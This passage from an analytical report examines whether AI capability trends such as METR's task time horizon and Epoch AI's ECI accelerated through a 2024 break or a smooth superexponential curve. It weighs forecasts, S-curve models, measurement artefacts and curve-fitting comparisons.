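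| Doublings | Time if each takes 10% less | Time at a constant 4.5 months | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 months | 23 months | 8 hours |
| 10 | 29 months | 45 months | 256 hours |
| 20 | 40 months | 90 months | 131 working years |
| 40 | 44 months | 180 months | 137 million working years |
| infinitely many | 45 months | never | infinite |

Solving for the time horizon h at time t gives

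h = h₀ / (1 − t/10T)^6.58,

where h₀ is the starting value. This is a hyperbolic curve. The doubling time falls in a straight line, losing one month for every ten that pass, until it reaches zero.

#### Objections to the curve

Critics of the forecast pointed out that the date when the time horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time, T, and the 10% reduction, not on the starting time horizon. An AI that started at 15 nanoseconds with the same first doubling time would need 44 months to reach 15 minutes, then one more month to reach infinity. This shows how much of the forecast comes from its formula, though the curve could still be a fair approximation over a short period.

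The forecast's first version fixed the reduction at 10%, with little reason given for that number. With a 5% reduction, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months instead of 45, and with 15% it would do so after 30. Past data can't settle the choice of curve either. Critics found two three-parameter superexponential curves that both fit METR's series closely. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other reached a time horizon of only a few months by then.

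It is also unclear whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last. The forecasters suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be half as hard as going from one hour to one week. Each step is about six doublings, so this agrees with the 10% rule (0.9⁶ is 0.53). But an amateur with good tutorials can often do a week-long job, whereas a year-long project usually needs someone with years of experience, and there are far fewer worked examples of long projects to train on. Fithian also found that, in METR's tasks, difficulty for AI rose faster with task length beyond 30 minutes than below. That is the opposite of what the rule requires, at least over the range he could test.

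Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticism. He treated the size of the reduction as uncertain in a later version of the model and agreed that a widely shared chart of the curve did not represent the model's output. He still disagreed with critics about method. The forecasters had never relied on the superexponential case alone.

#### The model since then

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original forecast. It relates the time horizon to effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) rather than to calendar time. Progress can therefore slow when compute or staff numbers grow more slowly, and speed up when AI does some of the research. By default, the model still assumes that the time horizon grows superexponentially even without AI-assisted research. The AI Futures Project argues that AI will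 eventually outperform people at all task lengths, but admits that this argument depends on how the time horizon is interpreted. Users can choose exponential growth instead.

How the time horizon is assumed to grow strongly affects the model's forecast. With Lifland's settings, the median date for an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff, was late 2030. One user who made the time horizon grow exponentially with effective compute got 2042.

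*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then shortened the forecasters' estimates of the time horizon's present doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate fell from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland's from 5.5 to 4.5, partly because new models had continued the fast trend since 2024. Someone who believed in a break in 2024 would have made the same change.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to avoid using the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they argued that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and that people disagree so strongly about the superexponential shape that their predictions end up far apart. They now favour coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

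Their simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the level for an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time for uplift minus 1 at 5 months. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more coding tasks. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* forecasts roughly exponential growth until shortly before the Automated Coder arrives, so even the best-known advocates of a superexponential curve no longer expect an obvious bend in the data for most of that period.

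Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the original scenario's pace, and later raised their estimate to about 75%. This is only an indirect test of the 10% rule, because the scenario also predicted other things, such as company revenue and AI-assisted research.

### Causes that act gradually

AI that speeds up AI research is a natural source of smooth acceleration, because each better model makes the next one come a little sooner and the effect has no single start date. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent speedup at Anthropic, which now makes progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold. The probability of a speedup that large by November 2026 was below 4% even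 in their fastest model-based forecast, made less than three months earlier. A gradual cause can evidently produce a change fast enough to surprise people who expected it, and in a short data series such a change could look like a break.

Progress could also be smooth without feedback, because it is the sum of many innovations in chips, data, training methods and software, and a sum of many small jumps can be smooth. Suppose innovations arrive at random and together add three doublings a year on average. If each adds a whole doubling, three arrive in a typical year, and the standard deviation of yearly growth is about 1.7 doublings. If each adds a hundredth of a doubling, 300 arrive in a typical year, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.17. Jumps that small would be invisible in a series with one model every few months.

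This argument explains why a trend would be smooth, but not why it would accelerate. For the trend to accelerate, innovations must arrive more and more often, perhaps because the field keeps hiring researchers and buying more compute. The argument also assumes that no single innovation is very large and that innovations arrive independently. The first reasoning models may have violated both assumptions, since they may have caused a jump worth about four months of progress, and developers changed several aspects of how they trained and ran models at the same time.

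### Smooth curves fitted to METR's series

Kwa and colleagues considered several alternatives to their exponential. A hyperbola fitted the time horizon poorly. They also discussed a double exponential,

log h = a + b·exp(c·(t + d)),

in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The doubling time shrinks by the same percentage every year but never reaches zero, so the time horizon never becomes infinite. When c is very small, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an ordinary exponential, so the double exponential can always fit at least as well. They set it aside because they had only 12 frontier models and the exponential already explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. With so few points, they thought extra parameters would probably fit noise. That was a decision about what 12 points could support, and it leaves open whether the true curve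 bends.

At first sight, METR's later data seem to give more support to smooth acceleration. The time horizon doubled about every 7 months from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-4 in March 2023, and about every 5 months from then to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. All three points lie on a curve in which each doubling takes about 6% less time than the one before. That curve reaches infinity around 2031.

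But a trend that changed speed only once would give the same result. Two straight segments that meet at GPT-4, with a doubling time of 7 months before it and 5 months ever after, pass through the same three points. An analyst who fitted the smooth curve to those points would still find that each doubling takes 6% less time and forecast infinity around 2031. The fit would spread one past change over the whole series and project continued acceleration from it. Placing the change in 2024 rather than at GPT-4's release leaves the same problem. The data would support continuing acceleration only if the doubling time kept shrinking after the supposed break.

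### The same dispute over the world economy

Economists have argued for decades over whether the long-run growth of the world economy followed one accelerating curve or a few separate regimes. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gives a well-known mechanism for a single curve. It starts from the idea that more people produce more inventions, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. For most of history, better technology mainly allowed more people to survive instead of making each person richer, so population growth sped up as the population got larger.

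If the growth rate is proportional to the population P, then

dP/dt = kP², which gives P = 1/(k(t₀ − t)).

Economists usually mean this kind of hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Kremer found that population growth did rise roughly in proportion to population over most of the past million years. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. By about 1500, those that had started with more land, and so room for more people, generally had better technology and denser populations. The AI series lack this kind of evidence for a mechanism.

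The curve stopped fitting population growth in the twentieth century. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to population estimates and calculated that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked later that decade and has fallen since, largely because people had fewer children as they became richer, which ended the feedback that had driven the acceleration.

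In a 2020 paper, David Roodman modeled the long-run growth of the world economy as superexponential growth with random shocks. He fitted the model to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years, and the median date at which output became infinite was 2047. He did not expect infinite output and took the result as a sign that the growth process is unstable. Kwa and colleagues cite the paper as an example of how uncertain forecasts from such models tend to be.

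Robin Hanson described much the same history as a series of regimes. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted world output over two million years with three exponentials, which he identified with ways of making a living:

| Regime | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

The last figure is the rate that the industrial regime approaches in Hanson's model, but the world economy has never doubled that quickly. Each regime was between about 140 and 250 times as fast as the one before, so a fourth regime with a similar speedup would double output every one or two weeks. Hanson considered this only weak evidence that such a regime might arrive within a century, because it rests on just two past transitions.

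Hanson's growth regimes blend into one another, so a history can consist of a few distinct regimes without a sudden break. If output is the sum of two exponentials, the slower one dominates at first and the faster one gradually takes over. This is the smooth-transition model, with the width of the transition fixed by the two growth rates. For farming and industry, the growth rate would take about 40 years to go from 10% to 90% of its increase. Hanson's best-known fit shows a more gradual transition to industry, because industry both competed with farming and needed its output.

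Ben Garfinkel reviewed this evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He found the case for a hyperbola weak and thought a series of exponentials was at least as plausible. Growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but whether it had been accelerating steadily for thousands of years before that is much less clear. Most figures for ancient population and output are rough guesses, so a pattern in them may partly reflect how historians filled the gaps. The choice between one curve and several regimes therefore depends mostly on a single well-documented acceleration, even though the record is thousands of years long.

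## The case that neither description is established

Both the regime view and the smooth-acceleration view assume that the measured trend comes from one process and that the scale measures it evenly. Either assumption could be wrong. Progress may consist of several S-curves, each rising fast and then leveling off, so that no pace lasts for long. Or the 2024 bend may come partly from the tests, in which case AI progress sped up less than it seems.

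### One S-curve on top of another

An S-curve, or sigmoid, begins as an exponential and flattens at a ceiling. Its yearly gain shrinks after the inflection point, which comes at half the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of airspeed records, which rose through three or four generations of engine. Each generation improved until it reached its limits, and each but the last was then replaced by a better one. The last generation's record of about 3,500 km/h still stands.

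Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizon h. Their model multiplies two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

b(t) = σ(δ₁t + δ₂)

r(t) = σ(θ₁t + θ₂)

Here b is the ability of the base model, r is what training to reason adds, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their sizes. For models without reasoning, r is zero. Ge and colleagues multiply b and r because reasoning is useless without a capable base model and makes a capable one much better.

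They fitted the model to 15 record-setting AI systems, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. The base curve passes its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after the release of o1-preview, and the reasoning curve passes its own on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. If they are right, only another breakthrough could keep growth exponential.

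#### What a new S-curve looks like from inside

On a logarithmic scale, the two technologies add up:

log h = log γ₁ + log b(t) + log(1 + γ₂ · r(t))

The base term can't produce a speedup, because a sigmoid's percentage growth rate falls from the start. Ge and colleagues prove a related result for a plain product of evenly spaced sigmoids, which grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each sigmoid levels off, and finally stops. Any speedup has to come from the reasoning term. While r is small, that term has the same formula as the smooth-transition model described earlier, so a new S-curve starts out as a rounded kink.

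Suppose older techniques keep adding two doublings a year, and a new one eventually multiplies the horizon by 64, or six doublings. (The table uses γ₂ = 63 and r = 1/(1 + 2^(−4(t − 3.5))), with t in years.)

| Year | Doublings from the new technique | Doublings in total | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.8 months |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 4.2 months |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 months |
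| 4 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 3.1 months |
| 5 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 5.2 months |
| 6 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 5.9 months |

An analyst at the end of year 2 might report a break. A year later, after the doubling time had shrunk twice in a row, smooth acceleration would look like the better description. By the end of year 5, growth would be almost back at its old pace. If the older techniques had levelled off by then, as the base curve does in Ge and colleagues' fit, growth would have nearly stopped.

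#### The comparison of errors

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error on the 15 horizons they were fitted to. The square root of that number gives a typical error in minutes:

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | error in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two sigmoids | probability of the task results | 204 | 14 minutes |
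| METR's exponential | error in the logarithm | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two splines (flexible curves) | probability of the task results | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two exponentials | probability of the task results | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

These errors are weak evidence about which curve is right. The two-exponential model reduces to METR's exponential when γ₂ is zero, so its error could not have been larger if both fits had minimised this error. Its error was more than eight times larger because it was fitted to a different objective. The single sigmoid had the lowest error partly because it was the only model fitted to minimise the error in the table. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that their models have more parameters.

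Squared error in minutes also gives almost all the weight to the newest models. A 30% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes adds about 2,700 to the total, whereas predicting zero for GPT-4's five minutes adds less than 30. A sigmoid that fits the recent models can therefore be badly wrong about the earlier ones. For example, a sigmoid with a ceiling of 205 minutes and the same June 2025 inflection point as Ge and colleagues' single sigmoid passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but gives GPT-4 a horizon of about three seconds.

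#### Did growth level off?

The single sigmoid reaches its inflection point, halfway to its ceiling, on 6 June 2025. METR put the leading models at 94 minutes that April and 109 minutes in July, so the ceiling must be around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on the same tasks. METR published that result in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, but the paper's data stopped one model earlier.

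The two-sigmoid forecast allows more growth. If it follows METR's exponential from 173 minutes, with a doubling time of 196 days, it reaches about four hours in February 2026 and about six in early June. Reasoning is then at half its ceiling, so it can at most double. If base models have nearly levelled off by then, the final plateau is around 12 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was already there. METR (2026) estimated its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and also tried several other ways of analysing the same results:

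| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| Rough correction for errors in the human times | about 8 hours (5 to 12) |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours |

All of these are above the four hours that the forecast implied for that month. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the result shows that the plateau had not arrived, but it doesn't show how fast the horizon was growing.

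METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a short news report that relies on The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling every 3.6 months.

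The forecast of a near plateau was wrong, and Astral Codex Ten puts it at the top of a list of sigmoids that people announced too early. But this failure does not rule out S-curves in general. The early part of a sigmoid contains almost no information about its ceiling, because doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early part unchanged. METR makes this point against logistic fits, and it explains why Kwa and colleagues, using slightly older data, placed the inflection point far in the future while Ge and colleagues placed it in the past.

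A third S-curve that started in 2025 or 2026 could account for the latest models. But a theory that adds an S-curve whenever growth continues can't be used to predict when growth will slow. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they did not claim to have a rigorous forecast of their own. Their claim about fragility doesn't depend on their dates being right.

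### A ruler with a stretched section

Fithian's finding that 30-minute tasks are hardly harder for AI than 2-minute ones comes from a model that he and Drew Nguyen fitted to the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. In this model, the chance of success depends on a task's difficulty for AI, θ:

log-odds of success = α − βθ

θ = f(log₂ t) + deviations

α is the ability of an AI, β is the same for all of them, and t is the human time. The function f converts human time into difficulty and can have any shape as long as it never falls. The deviations allow a task, or a family of similar tasks, to be harder or easier than its length suggests.

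On all 12 of the researchers' measures, this model predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than a model with the straight-line f that METR's formula implies. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which lie in the flat region of f. Elsewhere f is close to a straight line.

Converting an ability to a time horizon requires inverting f, so where f is flat, a small gain in ability becomes a large gain in time. Suppose difficulty normally rises by one unit per doubling of human time, but by only a quarter of a unit per doubling between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI developer whose models gain two units of ability a year would normally need about two years to get from 2 minutes to 30. With the flatter stretch, it would take six months, and then the horizon would go back to doubling twice a year. The apparent speedup would be a jump, with no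 lasting change in the growth rate.

In Fithian's fit, an AI with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely than one with a 4-minute horizon to succeed at tasks of any given length. An almost fourfold increase in the horizon therefore reflects a much smaller improvement in this range than elsewhere on the scale.

#### Why this doesn't explain 2024

The same analysis contains strong evidence that the flat region didn't cause the bend. The abilities (the values of α) don't depend on running f backwards, so the flat region can't affect them in the same way. After choosing a zero point and a unit for the abilities, Fithian and Nguyen found that these values almost exactly reproduce METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996).

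An R² that high allows only a small distortion. If the horizons are spread over about 15 doublings, from two seconds to 16 hours, the typical gap between the two series is about a quarter of a doubling. The speedup is far larger than that gap. Between early 2024 and November 2025, the horizon doubled about seven times, almost four more than it would have at the long-run pace.

This happens because METR fits a straight line through the flat region, and each AI's line also depends on all its shorter and longer tasks. METR's figures therefore track ability quite well even where they give the wrong human time for the tasks an AI can handle. Fithian's corrected horizons rise faster than METR's through the flat region, so the scale probably explains even less of the published speedup than the flat region alone would imply. Fithian and Nguyen do not dispute the growth that METR observed.

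They do warn that the straight-line relation may not continue beyond 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks at the time. If longer tasks include another flat stretch, the horizon could rise sharply there without a matching gain in ability. METR's newest results extend into that range.

### A distortion that two measures might share

The ECI also sped up in 2024, and its tests have no assigned human times, so the flat region can't have caused that speedup. But the content of both measures may have changed at about the same time. A critic of both has proposed that each began to include reasoning tests just as reasoning models arrived.

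The critic's argument about the ECI is based on benchmarks introduced in 2024 and after, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The critic calculates that these benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do, or about twice as sharply without an adjustment that pulls the estimates together. Developers were training their models in the same skills. An index that gives these skills increasing weight will rise faster, even if models improve no faster overall.

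METR's suite also combines two kinds of task, with 66 of the 228 being very short software actions and nearly all the others longer jobs with several steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 12% of jobs with 20 steps, while one that gets 95% right will finish 36%. Small gains on single steps therefore produce much larger gains on long jobs, so steady improvement could look like acceleration once models had mastered the short tasks. The share of METR's tasks that the best models solve does start to rise faster at about 25%, close to the 29% of tasks that are very short.

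One of METR's checks on Claude Opus 4.6 fits this account. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as solved, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. The model's real failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks. METR attributes the drop to the shape of its curve, which gives failures on very easy tasks almost no probability. The critic attributes it to fitting one curve to two groups of tasks that need different slopes. In either case, a single curve describes short and long tasks poorly.

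The argument is weaker for the ECI than for the time horizon. Epoch AI estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models and adjusts for it, so a sharper benchmark doesn't automatically make progress look faster. The distortion could remain only if the benchmarks also differed in the shape of their success curves, or if the mix of skills changed. METR doesn't estimate this sharpness for individual tasks. Fithian and Nguyen don't either. They use the same β for every task, so the close match between their ability estimates and METR's horizons can't rule out this distortion.

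This artefact would also be harder to detect than the flat region, because it can persist. If all the longer tasks separate models more sharply, the trend stays steep while models work through them. The steady pace since 2024 is therefore compatible with both a real new regime and this artefact. Fitting only the longer tasks and looking for a bend would test this directly, but models from before 2024 probably solve too few of them to give a reliable earlier slope.

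### What the choice of tasks and models can do

Even without a seam, 228 tasks are few for a scale that runs from one second to more than 20 hours. Repeating them helps less than it would if attempts were independent. In that case, an AI would pass or fail every attempt on about 60% of tasks, but Fithian and Nguyen found that the real share is 83%. An AI's result therefore depends heavily on which tasks happen to be in the suite.

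In an extreme case, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 when METR's public tasks are excluded. Almost all of the drop comes from four research-engineering tasks, on which the model did far better than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine. Even if they are, a handful of tasks can move the newest point on the chart by most of a doubling.

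When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, without strict rules for choosing them. It also changed the software that runs the tests. On the original tasks, the software change alone lowered GPT-4o's time horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270, which shortens the doubling time between these two models from about 113 days to 102. METR considers the software a small part of the overall revision, and some of the difference is random variation between runs. Both doubling times are far below the long-run figure of 196 days.

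Analysts usually include only models that set a record, which can also bias the trend, because record scores tend to be too high. If METR tested ten equally good models, each with an error of 0.54 doublings, the best score would be about 0.8 doublings too high on average. With two models, it would be 0.3 too high. Growth from two such models to ten could therefore add about half a doubling to the trend, compared with the almost four that need explaining.

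More frequent releases can also make progress look faster when analysts count each release as a data point. Epoch AI checked for this by preparing its data in four ways: record-setting models, the main numbered releases from three companies, the best score available on each day, and the same daily series with straight lines filling the gaps between records. The conclusions were broadly the same each time. METR also leaves out some models for lack of capacity, and at one point in 2026 its list of missing models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

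The choice of models matters more for the possible break in late 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's investigation of Anthropic, thezvi writes that public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading untenable, in thezvi's view, and raises the estimated speedup from 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate either figure.

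### How independent are the measures that agree?

The natural reply to these doubts is that different measures sped up at about the same time. In Epoch AI's comparison, the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests all sped up, and only WeirdML did not. The time horizon relies on METR's human times and the ECI on its choice of benchmarks, so an error in one can't distort the other. Their agreement makes it unlikely that a mistake in any one measure created the whole speedup.

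Comparing the three measures is much less useful for detecting errors they share than errors specific to one of them. The mathematics index largely reuses benchmarks that also count towards the ECI. All three measures test many of the same AI models, convert scores into ability with a logistic curve, and consist mostly of mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The three are closer to two partly separate measurements than to three independent ones.

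A more independent measure would use work that nobody had selected for easy scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points to OpenAI's data on tasks from its own research. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that its models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to mark them, while real work is messier. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-run trend, and they begin too late to show whether progress on such work sped up in 2024.

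## Can the data tell a break from a gradual bend?

There is much better evidence on whether growth sped up than on whether it did so suddenly or gradually. Testing the latter requires comparing breaks with smooth curves, but most estimated break dates for AI capability come from comparing a kinked line only with a straight one.

### Eight curves on four measures

The broadest comparison so far is the one that Epoch AI published in April 2026. It covered the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML V2. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest:

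| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | constant within each type |
| Piecewise | a straight line or a line with one break, whichever has the lower BIC | constant except at the break |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount every year |
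| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises quickly or slowly, depending on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·exp(ct) | rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

Here t is the number of years since the first observation, and y is the score or, for METR's measure, the logarithm of the time horizon.

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they forecast. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors in its predictions for later models. It then added one model at a time, refitting every curve and measuring the errors again after each addition. The forecasts began in January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI recorded the errors at five distances, from the next model to a year ahead, and had decided beforehand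 to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months.

When two curves fit almost equally well, a single unusual AI model could determine which ranks first, so Epoch AI also checked how stable the ranking was. It dropped one observation at a time, or a tenth of the series at a time where it had converted the scores to daily values. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique rather than a formal test.

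The reasoning split forecast best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The comparison is strong evidence that progress since 2023 has not followed one straight line, but much weaker evidence about what it followed instead.

On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. This result fits a break slightly better than a general acceleration, because a new training method might speed up progress only on the tasks that developers trained for. But the series is so short that it is weak evidence.

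The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight. In June 2024 nobody outside the laboratories could have divided models into reasoning and non-reasoning ones, because the first public reasoning model was still three months away. Epoch AI's method excludes later scores from each fit, but it can't prevent later knowledge from influencing the choice of curves. The piecewise curve, by contrast, needs several models from after a break to detect it, and until then it forecasts from the old trend.

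### Sorting models by type or by date

The reasoning split isn't strictly a changepoint model, because it sorts AI models by type rather than by release date. A changepoint model puts every AI model released after the break on the new trend line, whereas the reasoning split puts GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 without built-in reasoning, on the old one.

For some versions of the data, separating reasoning models from other models is the same as splitting the series by date. In the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, no model without reasoning set an overall record after o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024. If an analyst keeps only the record-setting models, sorting them by type gives the same two groups as cutting the series at that date. Fitting a separate trend line to each group is then equivalent to fitting a changepoint model with a known date, a jump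 and a change of slope.

The changepoint model and the reasoning split differ when the data include releases that set no record, as one of Epoch AI's four versions did. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, scored 137.6 on the ECI, about six points below the trend for reasoning models at the time. A changepoint model has a large error on this score, while the reasoning split predicts the gap.

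The piecewise curve that lost could bend but not jump, because the software Epoch AI used for it normally joins the segments. The reasoning split could do both, and Epoch AI gave it the dividing line in advance. The split's win may therefore be evidence that capability jumped in 2024, rather than that any break, including a simple kink, fits better than a smooth curve.

### Smooth shapes fitted to METR's task results

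METR first estimates each model's time horizon, then fits a trend to the horizons. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), the reanalysis that Korenblit built on, uses Stan to do both at once. It tries four trends for the ability of AI models over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve that levels off at a ceiling.

Moss compared the four shapes by ELPD-LOO, which adds up the log-probabilities that a model gives to observations left out of the fit. The four scores differed by at most about 6 points, and by at most about 3 when Moss included METR's older models. Moss concluded that all four shapes fit equally well.

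This score may not be very sensitive to the trend's shape. Analysts usually compute it by leaving out one result at a time. The same AI's results on the other tasks then provide most of the information needed to predict the missing one, so the trend adds little. Epoch AI's method of forecasting whole models released later is a harder test.

The shapes are similar over the past data but give different forecasts. AI reaches a time horizon of one month in September 2028 on the straight line, in January 2028 on the power law and in November 2027 on the quadratic. For a horizon of 125 years, the dates are July 2032, June 2030 and December 2029. The saturating curve almost never reaches either horizon. Moss considers the ranges around these dates too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exact.

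Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date hardly moved from the prior, so fitting such a curve to these data returns roughly the date assumed. *Think Fast* (2026), which measured how long a task AI models can complete without writing out intermediate steps, had a similar problem. An exponential explained 87% of the variation in these horizons and a hyperbola 82%. The date at which the hyperbola became infinite varied so much across random resamples of the data that the study used the exponential.

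Moss writes that a line with a break around the time of o1 looks better than a straight line on METR's original charts, but did not fit a piecewise trend. The main analysis used only METR's newer data, which begin at roughly that break.

The close comparison between the four shapes is therefore mostly a test of whether growth has kept accelerating since 2024. If there was a single break in 2024, the straight line should do well on such data, and it did about as well as the curves. The curves should also do no better than the straight line, but the power law leaned towards acceleration. Its exponent can bend the trend either way, and Moss found no support for values that would mean a slowdown.

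### What the newest ECI scores can rule out

The forum analysis that placed the break in March 2024 compared its kinked line with a smooth quadratic curve. On METR's frontier series, the kinked line had a better AIC than the quadratic, and the quadratic fitted much better than a straight line.

Epoch AI's September 2026 scores give the same ranking. The table shows the residual sum of squares for least-squares fits to the scores of the 18 record-setting models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In two of the fits, the pace rises evenly from its old value to its new one over a fixed period.

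| Shape | Residual sum of squares |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 167 |
| Quadratic | 89 |
| Change of pace spread over a year | 40 |
| Change of pace spread over six months | 33 |
| Sudden kink | 31 |
| Separate lines before and after the release of o1-mini | 19 |

(The kink and the two gradual changes all centre on late February 2024.)

The quadratic fits badly because it spreads the acceleration evenly over the whole period, while the data stayed flat for a year after GPT-4 and then rose quickly. The fitted curve is about three points too high in the spring of 2024 and almost four points too low by the end of that year.

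The strength of this evidence against the quadratic depends on the size of the measurement errors. The 90% interval for GPT-4 implies a typical error of about 2.8 points. If every score were that uncertain, the data would be about 40 times as probable under the kink as under the quadratic. BIC's penalty for the kink's extra fitted value reduces this ratio to about 10.

With the same errors, the data are only 1.7 times as probable under the sudden kink as under a change that took a year, and hardly more probable than under one that took six months. On this measure, steady acceleration since 2023 therefore looks unlikely, but a gradual transition during 2024 does not. The separate lines fit best, but the data are only about twice as probable under them as under the kink. These two models were almost tied on Epoch AI's older series, which starts in 2021.

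Even the case against the quadratic depends heavily on GPT-4, the only model in the series from before 2024. If GPT-4's true score were 120.8, the bottom of its interval, instead of 126.2, the ratio would fall from 40 to about 6, and almost no preference for the kink would remain after BIC's penalty.

#### Few records, and a date found by searching

These calculations also assume that the errors are independent, but in a frontier series they aren't. A model whose score was raised by luck holds the record until another model beats it. Models of the same quality with more accurate scores never enter the series, and the next model to enter is often lucky too. These errors average out more slowly than independent errors would, so 18 records contain less information than 18 independent measurements.

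In a January note on the time horizon's limitations, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in either direction, and more for the newest models. Fithian's estimates for some AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. Many of these AIs date from 2023 and 2024, so the measurements are especially doubtful in the period where the analyst is looking for a bend.

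Searching for the date of a break also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run at ten dates with independent results, would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates give similar results, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. AIC and BIC treat the date as one more ordinary parameter, which doesn't fully account for the search.

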